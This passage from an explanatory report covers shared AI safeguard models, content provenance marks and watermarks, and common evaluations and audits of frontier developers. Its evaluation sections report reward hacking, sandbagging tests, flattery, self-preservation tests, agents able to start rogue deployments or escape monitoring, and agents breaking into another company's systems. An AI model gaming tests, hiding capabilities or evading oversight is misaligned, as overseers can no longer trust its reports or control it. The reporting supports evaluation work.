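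The safeguard did much better when it checked one rule at a time. On policies with exceptions and conditions, its score rose from 2% to 42% when each question came with the relevant exceptions, so its main difficulty was handling the whole policy at once. An adopter could split its policy the same way, but a policy of that size has about 29 rules, so each conversation would need about 29 checks. Most filters also don't need an exact list of violations, since they can block a message after finding one.

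The drop on invented concepts fits a problem that Ponak describes. A model can do well on a safety test because its built-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, then fail when an adopter's rules differ. Good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that a model will follow an unusual policy.

Safeguard models also tend to perform worse in languages with less training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had an F1 of 0.97. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Alibaba's safeguard matched human judges' labels on all 50 Korean examples but 35 of 50 Swahili examples. The judges read Korean translations of the answers, so translation errors may explain part of that gap.

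Makers' own tests are less reliable for ranking models, though Mistral is fairly candid about its results. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, Mistral's Shieldstral led with an F1 of 0.84, ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B at 0.80 and Qwen3Guard at 0.76. But on one set of multilingual prompts, it scored 0.70 against 0.86 for Nvidia's model. Results also depend on testing choices. Mistral scored Qwen3Guard twice, counting its "controversial" label first as unsafe and then as safe, and averaged the two scores, while *PGuard* (2026) counted the label only as unsafe.

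### How safeguard models spread

Open weights make safeguard models easy to adopt. OpenAI and Mistral use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify a model and sell products that include it. Nvidia built Nemotron 3.5 on Google's Gemma 3, so adopters have to accept Google's list of prohibited uses as well as Nvidia's own terms.

Much of the sharing goes through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded in February 2025 (Engadget, *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*). It started with $28 million (ROOST, *Coop for Kyodo*). ROOST and OpenAI worked together on gpt-oss-safeguard for months before its release. ROOST also runs a model community where developers share safeguards, test results and examples of well-written policies. Mistral, Roblox and several smaller companies have since added models.

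ROOST offers two free tools for handling messages that the models flag. Coop is a console where people review flagged content, and Osprey is a rules engine that acts on it automatically. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*, and it handles more than 50 million events a day.

In November 2026, OpenAI connected a new classifier for child sexual abuse images to Coop. Coop already worked with a similar Google service, so organisations can now use the two rivals' detectors side by side. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to the authorities (ROOST, *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). OpenAI also published the classifier's test results. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step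 Forward for Child Safety*, call this a first for a field in which platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers.

Companies that don't want to run a safeguard themselves can use a cloud service. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails can check text from any vendor's model, including models that run outside Amazon's cloud. The customer sets the strength of each filter and describes forbidden topics in ordinary language. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the customer chooses the level at which to block.

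Download counts are a poor guide to how widely companies use the open models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 7,444 downloads of Nemotron 3.5 and 166 of Shieldstral in one month of 2026. But a company may download a model once and use it to check billions of messages, and repeated downloads may come from a researcher who never puts the model into a product.

In Varian's best-shot model, one party builds a good filter and everyone else uses it. This market fits the model only partly. Many small companies rely on other companies' work, but at least seven large ones publish competing safeguards. Their needs differ in speed, language and type of content, so the best filter for one may be a bad choice for another. Publishing a safeguard can also benefit a company commercially. Nvidia optimised its safeguard for its own chips, and every safety check needs computing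 power.

### Whether rivals run each other's safeguards

There is no public sign that any frontier developer runs a rival's safeguard model as the main filter on its own chatbot. OpenAI uses its own Safety Reasoner and classifiers, and Anthropic trains its own classifiers. Mistral uses Shieldstral to screen training data and to check requests and answers in its assistant, Vibe.

The companies explain why they built their own tools, but not why they rejected a particular competitor's. OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, which helps when it launches a model under strict rules and relaxes them later. Mistral objects that most safeguards have fixed categories that adopters can't change without retraining. Its science chief, Pierre Stock, argues that safety tools should run on the adopter's own systems and follow the adopter's own policy. gpt-oss-safeguard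 already met both conditions, so Mistral probably built Shieldstral partly to have a smaller model, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 20 billion.

The version that OpenAI gave away is nearly as good as its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner did slightly better on ToxicChat, and there was no significant difference on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation test. But OpenAI has not published all the policies it uses with the tool. When it released a set of rules through ROOST for protecting teenagers, it noted that they didn't reflect all of its internal policies or safeguards. A developer that separates the model from the policy can share the model without revealing exactly what content it allows.

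Rivals' models are, however, used together in less visible ways. Microsoft, which trains its own models, applies its filter by default to the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Nvidia used models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral to help create training data for Nemotron 3.5, so two safeguards with different names may share some mistakes. Researchers also use safeguards as judges. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used gpt-oss-safeguard-120B to grade how several developers' models answered harmful requests, so an error in that safeguard could distort the results for all of them.

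### Behaviour documents that others may reuse

Developers can also share the text that describes how a whole model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, covers, for example, whose instructions come first when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, explains the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and the reasons for them. Both companies released their documents under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright as far as the law allows. Competitors may copy, edit or train on either text without permission or credit.

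In *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a team at Hugging Face trained a version of a Mistral model using principles that Anthropic had published with its research. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and the team trained it on the results.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a rival's document as its own. OpenAI's reasoning models learn the company's safety policies during training, so the text is of limited use to a competitor unless it builds and tests a similar process. A smaller developer might gain more from copying, since it could start from a detailed draft and change the parts that don't suit its product. It could also turn individual rules into questions for a safeguard model without any new training.

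## Marks that identify AI-made content

The usefulness of marks that identify AI-made images, recordings and text depends much more on what other companies do than the usefulness of a safeguard model, which benefits the company that installs it even if no competitor does the same. If only one image generator marks its pictures, an unmarked picture could still come from any of the others, and even a marked picture looks ordinary on a platform that ignores the mark. Content marking is therefore a good test of whether competitors will adopt a standard with an extreme network effect, one that is worth little until the others adopt it too.

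### Signed metadata

The main standard for recording a file's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which combined a project from Adobe with one from the BBC and Microsoft. The record, or manifest, goes into the file's metadata, the information that travels with a picture without being part of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed statements tied to the file. The process has four steps:

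1. When a camera, editing program or AI system saves an image, it writes the manifest, which can state what made the image, when, with what edits and whether AI was involved.
2. It adds a fingerprint of the image, a short code that stops matching if someone changes the protected parts of the file.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company behind the tool, such as Nikon or OpenAI.
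4. A viewer opens the file in a validator, a program that recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

A valid result shows whose product made the statements. It doesn't prove that the picture is truthful, because a camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene.

Screenshots, format changes and most uploads delete the manifest. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the manifest, but an ordinary "Save as" removed it. A validator then finds nothing, and the viewer can't distinguish the AI video from one filmed on an old phone.

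### Watermarks inside the content

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, changes an image's pixels in a pattern too slight for people to notice, and a detector looks for that pattern. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the watermark can survive where the manifest doesn't, but a watermark holds much less information than a manifest.

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might do equally well with "overcast" or "grey", and normally it uses a random number to choose. As Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains, a watermarked model replaces that number with one it calculates from a secret key and the preceding few words.

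A simplified version shows how detection works. At each position, the key gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. The model draws two words using its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either if they tie. No word gains an advantage over time, because its score changes with the words before it, but the chosen words score 1 more often than they would by chance. When the two draws differ, the chosen word scores 1 three times out of four, since it scores 0 only if both words do. When the draws are the same word, it scores 1 half the time. If the draws differ half the time, marked text averages 0.625 per word and other text 0.5.

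| Length in words | Typical score, unmarked | Typical score, marked | Chance that unmarked text scores as high as typical marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 62.5 | 1 in 170 |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | 1 in 3 million |

Short passages therefore give unreliable results. So do passages with only one right word at each point, such as the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, because both draws will be the same. Computer code also leaves less room for a watermark than most prose does.

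### Competitors that adopted Google's watermark

Camera makers adopted C2PA early. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its photos, and *Dream machine* (2026) lists later support from Sony, Nikon and Canon. Adobe's editing programs preserve the record of changes. OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to its images in 2024, and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator was using it by early 2025. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to sign photos in its own camera app.

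Google's SynthID watermark spread later, but its adoption by competitors is more surprising. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company began putting SynthID into its images on 19 May 2026 and added audio on 31 July. The voice company ElevenLabs, South Korea's Kakao and Nvidia also use SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple as a partner. Anthropic uses a version of Google's published method for text.

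| Developer | Signed metadata | Watermark | Who can check for the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A growing number of its media tools | SynthID in images, video, audio and text | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | Images, since 2024 | SynthID in images and audio; its own textGrain for text | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and organisations, for text |
| Anthropic | Supported files, since 2026 | A version of SynthID for text | Approved organisations |

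OpenAI accepted Google's watermark, although no frontier developer is known to use a rival's safeguard model as its main filter. It probably did so because a watermark doesn't reveal what a developer's policies allow, and a better one hardly makes a chatbot more attractive. OpenAI also gained a mark that Google had reason to support in its own products. *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) reports that Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos and was adding its detector to Search and Chrome.

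For text, OpenAI built textGrain instead. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that the company found textGrain matched or exceeded other methods, including SynthID, and plans to release it as open source.

Developers that use the same marking method can't necessarily detect each other's content. Anthropic uses its own key, so its detector can't recognise text from Gemini, Google's chatbot. OpenAI's public checking tool covered only OpenAI's content when it launched. Google's paid service for businesses goes further by detecting content from its own models and other popular ones, though it began with a small group of partners.

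### How many marks reach the viewer

A label appears only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads it and tells the user. If 80% of AI images carry a mark, 70% of those marks survive, and platforms show a label for 70% of the surviving marks, viewers see a label on about 39% of AI images.

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) tested 50 image generators in early 2025 and found machine-readable marks in only 19. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models had marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Six apps had an undisclosed invisible watermark from an open-source library used with models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Many other apps using the same models had no detectable watermark. Companies can therefore get a watermark from the software they use without choosing it, and can also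 lose it without noticing.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms to test their labelling. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often missed content from their own tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, then explained many of the failures.

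| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% | Some of Meta's |

Meta, OpenAI and Google had all followed a published standard. Meta put its tag in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in C2PA manifests but used different versions of the specification. LinkedIn read the manifests and ignored the ordinary tag. Instagram seemed to do the reverse, although its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC advised adding both tags, which would take a developer very little work.

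Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit than in the first. Both audits came before the marking laws took effect and before other changes. In May 2026, for example, YouTube started to detect AI videos automatically, and it permanently labels any whose C2PA metadata confirms that AI made the whole video, according to The Decoder's *YouTube will try to automatically flag AI videos starting this month* (2026).

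Chatbots could not reliably identify AI-made videos without a visible mark. The media analysis company NewsGuard removed the visible Sora logo from 20 false videos and showed them to three chatbots. ChatGPT failed to identify 92.5% as AI-made, even though its developer also built Sora, and Gemini missed 78%.

### Who controls the marks

Google, Meta and OpenAI all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so some of the companies that write the standard also run the generators and platforms that are supposed to follow it. C2PA's trust lists determine whose signatures validators accept. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warns that platforms could penalise or dismiss work from small news outlets and independent creators who aren't on the lists (Fortune, 2025).

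Being on a list is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that C2PA certifies products largely on the maker's own report, without examining how they work or reading their code. Validators don't have to check whether a company has revoked a certificate. After someone showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still accepted the signature, while another certified validator rejected it.

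The same analysis found that an attacker can replace a manifest's timestamp unnoticed, and that some signed files become impossible to verify when certificates expire. An image from an Arizona government trial passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4 fixed none of the remaining problems. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it for journalism or legal evidence yet.

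Whoever holds a watermark's key and runs its detector controls who can check for the mark. Google first offered its SynthID detector to journalists and media professionals through a portal, then opened it to everyone through the Gemini app. Text detectors remain restricted. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools can apply to use the company's detector. Restricting access makes the mark harder to remove, because anyone with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the detector stopped finding the mark. But it also prevents ordinary readers from checking the text.

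### What the marking laws changed

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output as AI-made in a way machines can detect. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. According to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of annual revenue. Free and open-source systems aren't exempt, but the duty applies to the provider of the app or website, so a developer that only publishes model weights can leave marking to others.

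A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to the European Commission, companies that sign can rely on the code's measures, while others have to prove to national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that agreed to the rules. The code exempts text under 200 tokens (pieces of words). It requires both a watermark and metadata for images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude will begin digitally watermarking marking AI-generated text and images*. However, Anthropic's guide still lists only metadata for image files.

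California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio, and requires large AI providers to offer the public a free detection tool. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must start showing users the origin data in files in January 2027, which would address the weakness that Indicator found. Camera makers' duties begin in 2028.

The laws' effect is clearest for text. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced text marking in 2026 and gave the EU law as the reason. OpenAI had reportedly built a text watermark years earlier but held it back because people could get around it. For images, OpenAI and Google adopted marks before the rules applied, although they knew rules were coming.

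A legal deadline also reduces the disadvantage of going first. When Anthropic announced its plans, TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* predicted that Claude would lose customers who wanted to hide their use of AI, unless the other big developers quickly followed. The law required them to follow in the EU, but the risk of losing these customers remains elsewhere. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU and lets business customers elsewhere opt in for some models.

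### Removal, privacy and unmarked fakes

Marks are more useful against careless copying than against a determined forger, because anyone who wants to remove a mark often can. Soon after Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude, a developer released a tool that he says removes it, according to CREATe, a research centre. OpenAI uses both metadata and a watermark for images, so that the watermark may survive when the metadata doesn't. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

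The privacy objection applies mainly to metadata. The World Privacy Forum warns that C2PA could generate large amounts of data about creators and link it to commercial, government or biometric identity systems. Anthropic says its marks identify only Claude, never the user. C2PA also lets tools leave sensitive details outside the protected part of a file so that people can delete them later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location unprotected in this way, but Golaszewski and colleagues were able to insert a false location, which a validator displayed without a warning.

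Marks on one company's content do not help people identify fakes from a generator that adds none. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* reports that in some experiments, people who saw labelled content found unlabelled content more truthful. If that effect holds on social media, unmarked fakes could become more convincing when only some companies mark their content.

Google partly addresses this problem by marking real photos too, and Meta plans to label photos from Pixel phones on Instagram. But this creates another opportunity for forgers, who could sign a genuine photo as AI-made. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests that a shared store of manifests could one day help photographers counter this if they had signed the original. Most existing cameras can't sign photos, so many genuine photos will have no mark for years to come.

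## Common tests and shared evaluators

Tests for dangerous abilities are much less uniform than watermark checks. A detector for Google's watermark runs the same check on every image, whichever company's model produced it. But two developers may both report that their models can't carry out a serious cyberattack after testing them in different ways. One may have given its model hacking tools while the other didn't, or tested the finished product while the other tested an earlier version. They may also have used different prompts and set different pass marks.

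Even the number of attempts can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 5% of its attempts, and two developers both treat any result below 20% as safe. The first counts single attempts and reports 5%, so the model passes. The second allows ten attempts and counts a success if any of them works, which gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the same model fails.

Competitors can't always reproduce each other's pass marks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to set a useful limit, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A competitor could survey its own researchers, but they would be judging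 a different model against different jobs.

### One model, two scores

METR, the non-profit that reviewed that report, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, getting credit through a flaw in the test without doing the intended work. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

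A few disqualified answers can change the estimate a lot. If a model completes 11 of 20 tasks that take a person 13 hours, its success rate is 55%. If two of those successes were hacks, the rate falls to 45%, and the task length at which the model succeeds half the time becomes shorter. A developer that skipped the review could report a time horizon twice as long as METR's for a model that was no more capable. When METR (2026) evaluated a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, the measurement again depended heavily on the method.

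### What a common test has to specify

OpenAI wants outside assessments to disclose the system, tools, methods, resources and checks. Its playbook also asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing and what the tasks involve. They should also report the model's reasoning setting and safeguards, the number of attempts, and the time, computing effort and cost, as far as security allows.

The description of the system should include the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, remember earlier steps and retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking exercises when the harness condenses earlier steps so that the model doesn't lose track of them. The token budget matters just as much. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest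 budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the system could do.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. At $10 an attempt, the model that succeeds 5% of the time costs an attacker about $200 per success. That is cheap enough to be worrying, even though a 5% success rate seems low.

The checks for distortion have to cover errors in both directions. A model may look more capable than it is because it saw the answers in training. It may look less capable because a file is missing, because it refuses the task, or because it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release or make OpenAI remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment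 test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the control samples, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

Tests with different purposes need different set-ups. Comparing two models fairly requires the same conditions for both, while finding the most that each can do requires the best harness for each. Testing safeguards requires an attacker as resourceful as the ones the developer fears. For comparisons of coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex program as a shared harness. Competitors might reasonably worry that it suits OpenAI's models best. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code changed the scores and the costs. Competitors would probably find it easier to agree on a fixed set of several harnesses, which OpenAI also accepts.

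### Inspect, Petri and AILuminate

Inspect is an open-source program for running evaluations, which AISI (then the AI Safety Institute) released in 2024. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them and a way of scoring the answers. Evaluators can run it on another company's model without rewriting the test. METR moved to Inspect from its own program, Vivaria, when it expanded its set of tasks, and then retested models so that it wouldn't mix old and new scores. Sharing Inspect makes fair comparisons easier but doesn't guarantee them, because two companies can still choose different budgets or pass marks.

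Anthropic's Petri, which came out in October 2025 and runs on Inspect, tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. One AI model, the auditor, then acts out the situation with the model being tested, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. AISI used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can test hundreds of situations with little effort, but the scores depend on which models play the auditor and the judge, so developers would have to agree on both before comparing results.

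AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Version 1.0, from December 2024, had more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, hate and privacy. Developers could practise on some prompts, but MLCommons kept the grading prompts hidden. Automated evaluators checked whether each answer broke the rules.

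The grades compare how often a model's answers break the rules with how often a reference system's do. If the reference broke them on 2% of prompts, a model would get "Very Good" for a rate below 1%, "Good" for 1% to 3%, "Fair" up to 6% and "Poor" above that. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate. In the first published results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good" and GPT-4o got "Good".

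A customer can understand such a grade more easily than a developer's own risk rating. But the 2024 test used single prompts, so it didn't measure how a model behaves when it works for hours with tools or when an expert keeps attacking its safeguards. MLCommons published a draft jailbreak test in October 2025 to fill part of that gap.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested whether Claude models prioritized the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, help with harmful requests and attempts to get around safety checks.

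Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Claude models handled conflicting instructions well and often refused to answer when they might be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more worrying behaviour than OpenAI's reasoning models, and every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter. VentureBeat reported that o3 came out better aligned than Claude Opus 4. This finding is more believable than most comparisons between rivals because a company has little reason to invent a result that favours its competitor.

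The exercise also let each company use ideas that the other hadn't thought of. Anthropic pointed out that there are far too many possible scenarios for one research team to explore. But each company chose its own tests, and may have trained its own models against similar ones, which would give those models an advantage. The tests also left out GPT-5, which OpenAI launched before the results appeared. Relations between the companies were also poor. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of its terms in the same month that they published the results.

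In early 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, ran a broader comparison. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used one procedure at several companies, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR assessed whether AI agents inside each company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents at all four companies could start at least a small rogue deployment. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at product launches, so it can also cover models that a company uses internally but never releases.

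### One evaluator inside two rivals

An evaluator that works for several developers is a kind of shared component. Each client gets experienced testers without training its own, but also inherits their mistakes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its members use outside assessments to confirm their own results, add independent methods and bring in expertise they lack.

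In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced arrangements for METR to work inside the company, but on very different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out separate projects for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so some of the OpenAI terms below apply to only one of the four.

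| | METR at Anthropic | First phase at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with office space, company computers and internal tools | Agreed material for each project; for METR, mainly one large training run |
| Limits | No customer data or legally privileged information; model architecture generally off limits | OpenAI decides on requests for more access; no assessor can read internal Slack messages |
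| Talking to staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can publicly dispute a cut | Apollo and Transluce can say how cuts affected their conclusions |

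Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, reviews a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier.

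OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help outsiders find their own blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. This restriction may protect readers from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI influence over whether some of the most useful evidence is published.

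The new terms are still better than METR's earlier ones at OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report after a pilot review that summer, but they published only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

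A review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders gain from an evaluator who sees private information. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers still couldn't check most of the evidence, but they learned that the public wording was more reassuring than the private estimate.

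An evaluator shared by competing developers could carry secrets from one to the other, a risk that a shared open-source filter doesn't pose. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds model architecture partly for this reason, and METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports another proposal, which would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These restrictions are understandable, but they give up part of the benefit of sharing an evaluator. If METR finds a new way for agents to escape monitoring at Anthropic, the team at OpenAI may have to discover it again.

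Evaluators with several clients are also attractive targets for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case.

### From evaluations to audits

An outsider who tests a model learns little about whether the developer protects it from theft or follows its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes audits of whole companies. Auditors would verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

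The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice at the start of 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more private information, makes them less reliant on the company's word and covers the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3** requires further checks that aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
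- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, since METR can examine the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. OpenAI's first phase covers a few areas in depth but not the company as a whole. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

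Audit results would also expire. Each would list the conditions under which it held, and a major new release or a serious incident would trigger another review. This would prevent a company from using an audit of last year's model to sell this year's, but it would require far more auditors than now exist.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from greater demand for audits. But they also want an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modeled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

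### Training to the test

Once a test matters to customers or governments, developers have a reason to train their models for it. Training a model to refuse the test's requests for weapons advice makes it safer if it also refuses requests that the test didn't include. The danger is that the model learns the test's style and behaves well only on prompts that resemble it.

Hidden prompts help, but they may stay in the developer's logs after a test, as the evaluators who withheld theirs from Fable 5 feared. Test owners can regularly replace some of the prompts and compare results on the old and new ones. If a model gives bad answers to 1% of the old prompts and 4% of the new ones, while other models do equally well on both, its developer has probably trained on the old ones. Replacing prompts costs money every year, and a free public test may not have the funds.

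Shared tests of behaviour are harder to protect, because they can be compromised even if no one leaks the questions. If thousands of Petri conversations appear online, later models may learn from them what a staged scenario looks like. Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that models can already recognise some tests. Evaluators can reduce the problem by examining records of real use, which requires the kind of access that Anthropic has given METR.

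### When one evaluator misses something

Suppose an evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour, and four developers' models all have it. If each developer hires a different evaluator and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the developers share one evaluator, whose method either detects the behaviour in all four models or misses it in all four, the chance is 20%. The average number of missed cases is the same, 0.8 out of four, but with separate evaluators, at least one will almost certainly find the behaviour and can warn the others.

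Giving each developer two independent evaluators would reduce its own chance of a miss to 4%. OpenAI's four assessors offer less of this protection because they mostly examine different things. For example, METR studies a training run, while Transluce studies the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. If METR misses something in that run, the others may have no reason to look there.

Evaluators may also share a weakness if they rely on similar AI tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators that used the same model to read the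 records could easily overlook the same evidence.

### Who grants access and who pays

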